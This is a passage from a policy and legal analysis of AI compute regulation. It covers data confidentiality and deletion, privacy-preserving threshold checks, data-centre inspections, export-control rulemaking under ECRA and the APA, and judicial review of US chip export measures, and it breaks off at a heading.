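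Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), BIS must not make licence applications, licensing decisions or evidence from investigations public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is "in the national interest". This confidentiality clause protects a chip exporter's secrets from its competitors. It does much less to limit sharing within the government, because the same section directs agencies to give one another information relevant to export enforcement. The clause also makes BIS's decisions harder to scrutinise.

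Even a strong secrecy law can have exceptions that let agencies share data. American law has strictly protected tax records since 1976, but in April 2025 the tax authority agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of certain taxpayers, relying on an exception for criminal investigations. A compute statute should therefore name the agencies that may receive the data and the offences that justify sharing it. The receiving agency should have to apply in writing for each company, accept the same deletion date and record its access in the log. Two signs that this limit was failing would be requests for whole tables instead of single records, and a tax or immigration case that cites a compute file.

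Neither American statute sets a date for deletion. Federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives approves, so an official cannot erase a file on their own initiative. The statute has to set the retention periods. Ninety days might be enough for a customer below the threshold. The regulator could keep the record of a customer above it while the duty lasts and for a year afterwards, with longer periods only for open investigations and appeals.

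Training compute accumulates, so the regulator needs a running total of chip-hours, but it can delete each month's detail after adding it to the total. It should never delete the log of its own requests, because that log is the evidence of any abuse. Companies will notice that deletion has failed when the regulator quotes supposedly deleted figures in a new inquiry.

### Learning only whether the rule was met

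Sastry and colleagues suggest that new technology could let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. In the simplest version, which needs no new technology, an independent auditor reads the provider's billing records, compares the total with the threshold and sends the regulator a signed "yes" or "no". The regulator has to trust the auditor, and the auditor's office becomes another place from which information could be stolen.

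If officials may ask whether a company used more than a certain amount of compute, the law should fix that amount at the legal threshold and limit how often they may ask. Officials who can choose the amount could ask about 10^25 FLOP, then 5 × 10^25, and so on until they work out the real figure. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

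A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of an auditor to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can therefore be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

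For a compute threshold, the proof could work like this:

1. Each provider signs a statement of the chip-hours that the developer used.
2. The developer converts the hours into FLOP by a published formula and locks the figures in a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the numbers and stops the developer from changing them.
3. The developer's software produces a proof that the sealed numbers carry valid signatures and add up to less than 10^26.
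4. The regulator's software checks the proof and learns only that the statement is true.

The calculation is only addition and a comparison, so existing cryptography can handle it. The weak point is the first step, because cryptography can hide the record from the regulator but can't ensure that the record is complete or accurate. The proof would not reveal chips in the developer's own building, a provider that the developer did not mention, or a meter that gives false readings.

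Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. An inspector wants to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals the design. An information barrier is a device placed between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the radiation, and a simple computer inside a shielded case compares the result with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A green or red light shows whether the result meets the criteria, and the device erases the measurement.

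The inspector could hide a transmitter in the box, or the host could rig the light. To help reassure each other, they can build the device together, test it on known samples, and make several copies so that the inspector can choose one to use and another to take apart. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s because such a simple chip has few places to hide anything. An AI chip is much less suited to that kind of inspection.

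Sastry and colleagues also mention cryptographic escrow, which researchers proposed for nuclear talks with North Korea. The country would hand over an encrypted declaration of its nuclear sites at the start and unlock it piece by piece as the talks progressed. A cloud provider could likewise give the regulator an encrypted customer file that the provider could not later change and the regulator could not read without a judge's order.

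### What worked by 2026

American and Russian scientists have shown each other working information barriers. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos measured a plutonium weapon component in front of a Russian delegation, using a device that displayed only whether the component met the criteria. In 2016, a Princeton group reported a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which used neutrons to check whether two objects were identical without recording their shape. The group tested the method on metal cubes. No arms treaty has yet relied on either method to confirm that an object is a warhead.

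The gap between a demonstration and a usable system is wider in AI. Billing records are already usable, so a regulator can get the auditor's yes-or-no answer once a legislature provides for it. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready too. A more ambitious method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one. The chip holds keys that the manufacturer fused into it, starts only with signed software, and can issue a signed report on its own state. In principle, a developer could use it to prove that a certain safety test ran, or that a run stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the model.

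In April 2026, however, Ansari found that existing versions did not cover several chips working together, and a frontier training run needs hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had indicated that it would add support in a later generation. Similar technology also has a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's version, including by exploiting the way the processor guesses its next step and by disturbing its voltage.

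Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a list of the data used between them. A checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and sees whether the results match. The checker therefore has to handle the model and its data, which the developer wants to hide. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would avoid that, but Yonadav Shavit, a researcher whose work Ansari reviews, considered such proofs too inefficient at this scale. He proposed that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster for the checks. Ansari judges that these methods still need research. A statute written now should rely on auditors and billing totals, and require the regulator to switch to a more private method once independent testers have shown that it works.

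### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

A regulator sometimes has to inspect a site, for instance to count the chips a company says it has. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for protecting secrets during inspections. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state that it suspects of a violation, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. In return, the inspected state can negotiate how much the inspectors see, under what the convention calls "managed access".

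Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, a yes-or-no answer of the kind described above. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying, so it cannot block verification just by claiming secrecy.

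Most of this also applies to a data centre. Inspectors could pick racks at random, count the chips and check serial numbers against sales records. The operator could cover labels that identify customers, keep the inspectors away from screens and have them leave their phones outside. An inspector who asks for a login, or asks to return to the same customer's racks, is asking for more than a chip count requires.

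The convention's Executive Council of 41 states can also stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. This takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and the two states in dispute may not take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the cost.

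Nobody knows how well this safeguard works, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, despite public accusations of violations. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A domestic regulator faces neither risk when it inspects a company, so it is likely to inspect far more often, which makes a safeguard more necessary.

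Chemical sites and data centres also differ in what an inspector can find. A banned chemical leaves traces that sampling can detect, while a chip looks the same whether it trained a model to design weapons or to translate text. A chemical inspector loses little when a site covers its computers, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspector has come to examine. A visit can therefore confirm how many chips there are and how they are connected, but the inspector needs the records to learn how they were used.

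A company also doesn't have 41 governments to vote on its case. The nearest domestic equivalent is a judge who can hear an objection within a day, and the statute has to specify what happens if the judge doesn't answer in time. In that case the convention lets the inspection proceed, which makes sense for a suspected nerve-gas plant because its owners could clean it overnight. A cluster of 30,000 chips is much harder to hide, so inspectors doing a routine count can wait outside until the judge has ruled.

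## Making the rules in public

A statute can list the measures a compute regulator may impose and the information it may demand, but the regulator still writes the detailed rules. For example, it decides how to count chips across linked data centres and which customers count as high-risk. Under notice and comment, it must write these rules in public. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 requires this of most US federal agencies, but BIS is largely exempt.

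### What each step prevents

Suppose a regulator wants cloud providers to report every customer that rents more than 5,000 AI chips at once. The Administrative Procedure Act requires it to first publish a draft and name the legal power it is using. Courts have also made agencies disclose the studies they rely on. This makes it harder to hide the real reason for a rule. If officials chose 5,000 because a laboratory they dislike rents 5,200, they have to find a public justification for that number, and anyone can ask why it isn't 10,000.

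Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. A provider might show that its billing system records total hours but not the number of chips in use at one time, so it would need a year to write new software. A university might explain that 40 departments share its account. Such comments are one of the cheapest ways for officials who have never run a data centre to learn what complying with a rule will cost.

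When the regulator publishes the final rule, it has to explain the rule's basis and answer the significant objections. This hinders private deals. If the final version adds an exemption for one provider's customers, the regulator needs a reason it can defend using the public record, and rivals can read it.

However, much lobbying takes place before the draft appears. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of American rules on toxic air pollution, found that industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the regulator before publication as public-interest groups did. A statute can reduce this problem by making officials record such meetings in the public file.

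A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, which gives companies time to prepare or to go to court. If no court can hear their challenges, the regulator faces few consequences for answering public comments badly.

### An exemption from 1949

The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and court review (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security may still ask for public comments, and often does, but it usually decides when to ask and whether to reply.

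Congress created the exemption in 1949, in the first comprehensive export-control law. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (Recommendation 91-2, 1991), Congress cited the law's temporary nature, as an extension of wartime emergency measures, and its close relation to foreign policy and national security.

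The Conference, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, urged Congress to repeal the exemption. It observed that after more than 40 years, export controls did not appear temporary. It also doubted the second reason, because much of the Commerce Department's export work resembled that of other regulators, and other trade laws with foreign-policy implications had operated successfully under the APA. When necessary, officials could use the APA's existing exception, which excuses agencies from notice and comment when a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Under the blanket exemption, the department had "little incentive to provide generally accessible explanations for its actions".

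Even after repeal, the department could have claimed the foreign affairs exception for rule after rule. The Conference therefore wanted Congress to keep a clause of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The clause states Congress's intent that, "to the extent practicable", the department should publish export controls in draft for public comment before they take effect. If a control had to take effect at once, Congress wanted the department to take comments afterwards, consider them fully and reissue the rule in final form. The clause was more a request than a requirement, but the Conference thought it would encourage restraint.

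The Conference also proposed public comment on findings of "foreign availability". Under the 1979 Act, a company could export a restricted product if the buyer could already get it from a foreign source. Such a finding often affects many exporters, who may know more about foreign products than officials do. For an urgent licence application, the department could decide first, then publish the finding and invite comments for use in future cases. Foreign availability also matters for AI chips, since the argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China depends partly on what Chinese chipmakers can supply.

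In 2018, however, Congress kept the exemption in ECRA and left the clause on public comment out of the act's section on procedure. Instead, the president must notify two congressional committees before making any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it. This gives some lawmakers a chance to object, but the notice does not go to cloud providers or universities.

ECRA does require notice and comment in a separate section, 50 U.S.C. 4817, which sets up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that need export controls. In November 2018 BIS asked the public about 14 categories of technology under this section, including AI and advanced computing. But BIS can also control a technology under its general powers, so the requirement applies only when officials choose that process.

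BIS has mostly regulated chips through interim final rules, which take effect before it has received and answered comments. It issued its main chip controls this way in October 2022 and extended them with further interim final rules, including *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

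### The making and end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious chip rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, described in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The United States and 18 close allies were in the first tier and faced few restrictions. In the second, buyers without special approval could import up to 50,000 advanced chips per country. Countries in the third could import none. BIS also put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

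BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was an interim final rule that took effect the day it was announced. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, a delay that BIS said would let them study the rule and comment on it. But comments were also due on 15 May, so a company that used the whole period would have had to start complying before BIS could reply. BIS also scheduled a public briefing for 15 January, when the text was already complete.

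FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, who accused the government of rushing a complex rule "without robust stakeholder engagement". Ned Finkle of Nvidia claimed that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. Both men spoke for companies that were likely to oppose strict limits however BIS made them. But BIS could have checked a factual objection like Finkle's while the rule was still a draft, and then either changed the rule or refuted the objection in writing.

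On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the decision to complaints from the tech industry and other countries. The European Commission, for instance, objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The comment period had two days left, so officials could not have weighed all the comments before deciding.

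The rule stayed in the official regulations for another 18 months, despite headlines that the government had rescinded it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that part of it was. By telling everyone covered that the government would not enforce their duties, Commerce had changed those duties in practice. The Congressional Review Act therefore required Commerce to send the policy to Congress before it took effect.

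Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion, as a first step towards a new rule. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was only a first step, but said that the order to staff was definitive and that Commerce had not identified any draft or comment period the order belonged to. GAO's decision came a year after the announcement, and GAO cannot force an agency to obey.

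A dishonest official could revive a rule that remains in the regulations but goes unenforced, and use it against a single exporter. Nothing indicates that BIS did this. National Law Review reports that in November 2026 BIS formally removed the country tiers and the control on model weights through another interim final rule, with comments due afterwards.

Officials had meanwhile drafted a replacement. Commerce sent the draft to other agencies for review in late February 2026 without making it public, and the public learned of its contents from the press. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, the draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required a buyer building a cluster of 200,000 or more to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The government withdrew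 the draft in March, and Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that the official notice gave no details.

The investment condition came from earlier deals. Licences for chips going to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce confirmed it was discussing "formalizing that approach". If Commerce had published a draft rule before making the deals, it would have had to explain how such investment makes a chip less likely to reach a prohibited user.

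### Acting without a rule

BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for exporting specified items to certain persons or destinations. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the latest provision for these "is informed" letters.

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the published limits on exports to China, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion and later reported a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The public learned of the order because Nvidia, as a listed company, disclosed it to shareholders, which a privately owned chip designer might not have done.

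When officials later began to grant licences for the H20, Nvidia reported that they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, although they had published no regulation requiring it. If officials had first published a draft rule, lawyers, rivals and members of Congress could have challenged that condition before any company had to accept it.

Letters are easier to justify when they fill a short gap. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and about six weeks later BIS published a general rule covering such chips. The early order prevented some stockpiling, and the published rule soon applied the same restriction to other companies. A statute could allow such letters but make each one expire after 60 days unless the regulator had published a general rule by then.

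Guidance is less direct, because officials present it as an explanation of existing law. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued on the day it announced the end of enforcement. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It emphasised existing catch-all controls, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Another concerned Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models. Companies that used them risked penalties as severe as imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

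The first press release stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. A revised version published within days mentioned only risks. Few companies would rely on the milder reading when the penalty might be prison, so the wording of guidance can matter as much as the wording of a rule. A short comment period might have caught the problem before publication.

Officials can also announce a policy informally and write the rule later. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 exports essentially codified what the administration had said on social media in December, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). BIS released the rule two days before it took effect. By then, comments would have had little chance of changing the main decision.

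The public has no part in making voluntary accords. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police". The accord is not legally enforceable, but it could still affect companies that did not sign, because the signatories include some of the largest firms in the industry and a later rule might adopt whatever level of control they already have. Signing may not be wholly voluntary either, since Nvidia needs export licences from the same government. A statute could require the regulator to publish such agreements and forbid it to consider a company's refusal to sign in licensing decisions.

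### The case against more procedure

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticises the habit of answering every worry about government with more procedure. He argues that lawyers overrate procedure as a source of legitimacy and as protection against regulatory capture. The public also judges an agency by whether it does its job, and each added step takes time and staff away from that job. Delay favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Companies can pay lawyers and economists to make their comments on proposed rules effective, so more procedure may increase their influence.

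American rulemaking is slow. GAO found in 2009 that 16 rules it had examined took about four years on average, long enough for a compute threshold to become badly outdated. BIS took about as long to revise its rules on how companies must prioritise defence orders. It published a first draft in June 2010, received one comment, published a second draft and issued a final rule in August 2014, according to its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014).

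A public draft also warns the people the regulator wants to stop. A smuggler who reads in January that a chip will need a licence from June has five months to stock up. The Dutch government announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of some chipmaking machines. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch manufacturer ASML then rose from 8% in the first quarter to 46% in the third. These figures show how much equipment can move before a control takes full effect, though they do not prove that Chinese buyers were stockpiling, since ASML said it was filling old orders.

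This objection is strong for a ban on a particular chip but much weaker for a duty to report training runs or check customers, because stockpiling chips before such a duty takes effect would not exempt anyone from it. It also does not justify the process behind the Diffusion Rule. BIS gave companies about 120 days before they had to comply, and it could have used that time to take comments on a draft. Secrecy is also unreliable, since the press learned of the 2026 replacement while officials were still discussing it.

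Bagley is right that large firms have an advantage in a comment process, and a small company that rents chips is unlikely to comment on a rule that fills 41 pages of the Federal Register. But large firms still have access to officials without a comment period, and nobody else can then read what they asked for. The consumer advocate whom Sastry and colleagues want inside the regulator could write comments for people who cannot afford to.

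His argument also works best when the main danger is that government will fail to act. A compute regulator may instead abuse its power by acting, since an official who can skip procedure to impose a rule on a smuggler can drop a rule for a friend just as quickly.

### Faster ways to consult

Congress has already written a compromise for rules under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Like export controls, these rules are exempt from the APA's rulemaking sections. But the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* (2016) normally requires the agency to publish a rule and allow at least 30 days for comment. If "urgent and compelling circumstances" make this impracticable, the agency may issue a temporary rule immediately, with a brief statement of its reasons. Before any regulation becomes final, the agency must take comments for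 at least 30 days and answer them in writing. BIS's rules on defence orders fall under the Defense Production Act, so the bureau already has experience of consulting the public on national security matters.

Comments submitted after a rule is issued can still change it. BIS drew on comments about its October 2022 controls when it revised them a year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It clarified some exemptions but also made the controls on chipmaking equipment stricter. However, companies have to comply with the first version until it is revised. A firm that has cancelled a product cannot easily bring it back, and officials have more reason to defend a rule they have issued than a draft.

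Interim rules can also last a long time when there is no deadline for finalizing them. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an interim rule to help chip factories check their customers. Eight months later the final version was still only an item on the bureau's agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

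An automatic expiry date would press the regulator to finish reviewing an emergency rule. The rule could lapse after 180 days, for instance, unless the regulator had answered the comments and confirmed it. The statute would have to stop officials from reissuing the same rule just before it expires or moving it to another legal power. When the Export Administration Act expired in September 1990, the president kept its controls in force by executive order under an emergency statute. However, a regulator that missed the deadline would lose a control it might still need.

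A legislature could confirm the rule instead, but its vote may add little. British ministers can bring some sanctions regulations into force at once, and these lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within 28 days. The House of Commons last rejected a statutory instrument, the type of legislation that includes these regulations, in 1979. Making the regulator answer objections in writing would probably reveal more than a vote that the government nearly always wins.

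If publishing even a draft would reveal too much, the regulator could show it to an advisory committee whose members have security clearances. Export law has long provided for technical advisory committees, and the 1979 Act required Commerce to tell Congress each year how it had used their advice, according to the U.S. Code. Engineers on such a committee could notice that a definition accidentally covers gaming PCs. But many of the people who understand advanced chips work for companies that sell them, and early knowledge of a ban is valuable. The committee would need to include members who represent cloud customers and publish its advice once the rule is out, and members would need to be barred from using what they learn to benefit their employers.

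The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can veto. The Commission first consults experts from the member states and usually takes public feedback on a draft for four weeks. After it adopts the change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. The two American committees notified under ECRA have no such veto. The European procedure suits thresholds and definitions, but it is too slow for a chip that smugglers are already buying, and it does not require the Commission to answer each serious objection.

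For urgent chip controls, the best model is probably the Defense Production Act's procedure with a fixed expiry date added. The date is especially important because ECRA also shields BIS from most court review, so an exporter might have no way to make BIS comply with a duty to answer comments. Once a rule expired, however, the exporter could resume shipping, and BIS would have to show in an enforcement case that the rule was still in force.

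## Appeals and judicial review

A duty to answer comments or give reasons restrains a regulator only if someone outside the agency can overturn decisions that violate that duty. In the United States, federal courts can usually do this. But Congress removed most of that power for export controls, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faces much weaker judicial review than the agencies that regulate air pollution or broadcasting.

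### What a court can check, and how a firm gets there

The hypothetical small AI company that lost much of its rented compute after publishing embarrassing research could challenge the decision in court. Under the APA, a judge could examine the regulator's power (does the statute allow a cap on a company this small?), its procedure (did the company get notice and a chance to reply?), its reasons (did officials explain why a milder condition would not work?) and its facts (did the company train a model above 10^26 FLOP?). The judge would not make the decision again, so officials with sensible reasons and adequate evidence would win even if the judge would have chosen differently.

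To challenge a decision in court, a company first needs the decision to be final. An official who keeps requesting documents has not yet made a final decision. The company also needs standing, which means the decision caused it a concrete harm that a ruling could remedy. It needs a cause of action, which is a law that entitles it to sue over this kind of wrong. The Administrative Procedure Act provides one against most federal agencies. Finally, the company needs access to the evidence, because courts normally review the file that officials had when they decided, and a company that cannot read the file has to guess what to rebut.

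From 1984 to 2024, the Chevron doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that the APA requires judges to interpret the law themselves. A regulator that counted two years of unrelated jobs as one "training run" would now have to persuade the judge that this was the best reading of the statute. Congress can still give an agency discretion, however, and a statute that let the regulator add up compute "as it considers appropriate" would remove much of the protection that *Loper Bright* restored.

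### What remains under the export statute

ECRA's exemption from APA review does not cover penalties for violating export controls or for taking part in certain foreign boycotts. A company accused of a violation gets a formal hearing and can then ask a court to review the penalty. A firm that obeys a bad rule cannot get to court this way. It would have to export without a licence and wait to be punished, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

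Companies can still bring two other kinds of claim. Courts will hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them, so a company could argue that BIS refused it a licence in retaliation for its speech. A company can also claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers.

Judge Katsas's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) showed how little an ultra vires claim offers. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the company used the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive American exports. Changji denied using forced labour. It also argued that ECRA tells the department to list foreign parties for threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism, and that human rights appear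 only in a different part of the statute.

To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The court compared the company's claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. It found no such prohibition, and ECRA also contains a catch-all clause that lets the department take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid. The court deferred further to the department because the case involved foreign policy and national security.

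Changji also relied on BIS's own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" before a listing. The court doubted that an ultra vires claim could rest on a regulation. It also declined to examine the evidence of forced labour, so it never considered whether the department had its facts right. For drafters, the case shows that a catch-all clause can undo a closed list of powers, and that a safeguard that exists only in the regulator's own rules may be unenforceable.

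*Loper Bright* probably does not change this, because the Court was interpreting the APA, which ECRA excludes. The D.C. Circuit had already held that challengers face a harder test in ultra vires review than under *Chevron*. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court repeated the comparison of ultra vires claims to a Hail Mary pass.

### A listing that failed under the APA

Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, had a much easier route to court. In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell its shares. The department acted under a 1999 defence statute that Congress had not exempted from the APA, so a judge could examine the department's reasons and evidence.

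The department relied on weak evidence, mainly Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that its founder had received from a Chinese ministry for helping to build "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing. He found that the department had probably failed to show that the Chinese military owned or controlled Xiaomi or was affiliated with it. He was also sceptical that serious security interests were at stake, because the department had not used its listing power for almost 20 years. The department agreed to drop the listing that May.

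A company can still lose under APA review. In 2025 another judge of the same court rejected several of the department's reasons for listing DJI, a Chinese drone maker, but upheld the listing because one of the remaining reasons had enough evidence behind it. Changji lost without a judge testing the evidence in this way.

### Due process and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law, and an exemption from the APA does not remove that protection. A company must first show that it has a liberty or property interest at stake. Courts generally find no property right in a benefit that officials are free to refuse, so a first-time applicant for a chip licence probably has no claim. A company has a stronger claim if BIS revokes its existing licence or a regulator shuts off a cluster the company has rented. The court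 would then weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the burden they would place on the government.

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could challenge the procedure. The court ruled that the government should have told the company about the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president acted. It did not require officials to disclose classified evidence.

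Classified evidence is common in export cases. According to Visual Compliance (2020), a BIS rule sets out how the agency submits such evidence to a reviewing court *ex parte* and *in camera*, meaning without the other side and in private. This protects sources, but it also hides mistakes. Suppose an intelligence report appears to link a chip buyer to a Chinese missile laboratory but is actually about another company with a similar name. The exporter could quickly spot the error, but a judge who sees only the government's file probably would not.

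### A price on export licences

ECRA forbids charging any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of an export licence application, and this prohibition may be specific enough to satisfy the D.C. Circuit. Even so, since August 2025 the government has sought a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, and no chipmaker is known to have asked a court to stop it.

The first version concerned Nvidia's H20 chip. President Trump said he had asked for a payment to the country in return for releasing the chips, and officials told Nvidia to expect to pay 15% of its revenue from them. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned investors that such a request "may subject us to litigation" and benefit competitors that did not have to pay. Capital Brief reported that Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20 chips under the new licences. Fifteen House Democrats objected in a September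 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), that no percentage of sales could justify selling the chips if they posed an unacceptable security risk.

In December 2025 President Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200, with a 25% share. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis by lawyers who advise Congress, explains how the administration carried it out the following month:

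1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip.
2. BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test it before it can go to China.
3. When the chip enters the country for the test, the government collects a 25% import tariff.
4. The chip leaves for China under a BIS licence.

The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. President Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply only to chips bound for China. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* cites a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. A 25% tariff at that price would be $6,750 a chip, or $13.5 billion on two million. But according to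 MLex, China had still not formally approved the imports in May 2026, although BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies.

Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports an account of how the arrangement came about from Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. After lawmakers interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026, Meeks said that the president had first demanded half of Nvidia's profits from H200 sales to China, that Teter had objected to a licence fee, and that the administration then designed the tariff to get around the law. Meeks is a political opponent of the president, but his account fits the sequence of events.

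### Whether the payments are legal

Vivian Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the tariff is effectively a licence fee collected at a different point. The Congressional Research Service finds it debatable whether the tariff is a fee "in connection with" a licence, and notes that no court appears to have interpreted those words. Defenders could say that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and would not apply to chips that Nvidia made in the United States and sent to China. Dong has the better argument, because BIS's testing rule is the only evident reason for bringing chips bound for China into the United States.

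A second objection comes from the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it to charges closely tied to exporting, such as a tax on insurance for export shipments. The Court allows general taxes that also fall on exporters, and fees that pay for a government service, but a charge of 25% of a chip's value seems too large to be a fee for processing a form.

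The change from a revenue share to a tariff may have strengthened this constitutional objection. H20 chips could go straight from Taiwan to China, so the government could argue that nobody had exported them "from any State", but H200 chips have to enter the United States and leave again. It is still uncertain whether the tariff is an export tax, since the government collects it when the chips arrive. If a court decides that it is, Congress cannot make it lawful by passing a statute.

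The third objection is that the chip scheme may not fit the purpose of section 232, which is to adjust imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the scheme as adjusting imports in order to collect tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different statute, on economic emergencies, did not authorise any tariffs, and observed that section 232 does authorise duties. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs, but the Service adds that *Loper Bright* may call this deference into question.

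Dong also argues that the president has imposed a tax without authority from Congress. Because this is a constitutional claim, it avoids ECRA's limits on review. A claim under the fee ban would have to pass the ultra vires test. Dong is probably right that the ban meets the requirement of a specific prohibition, which Changji could not meet. But the claim could still fail the first part of the test, which requires that Congress has excluded review only by implication, because ECRA expressly excludes APA review.

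### Who could sue

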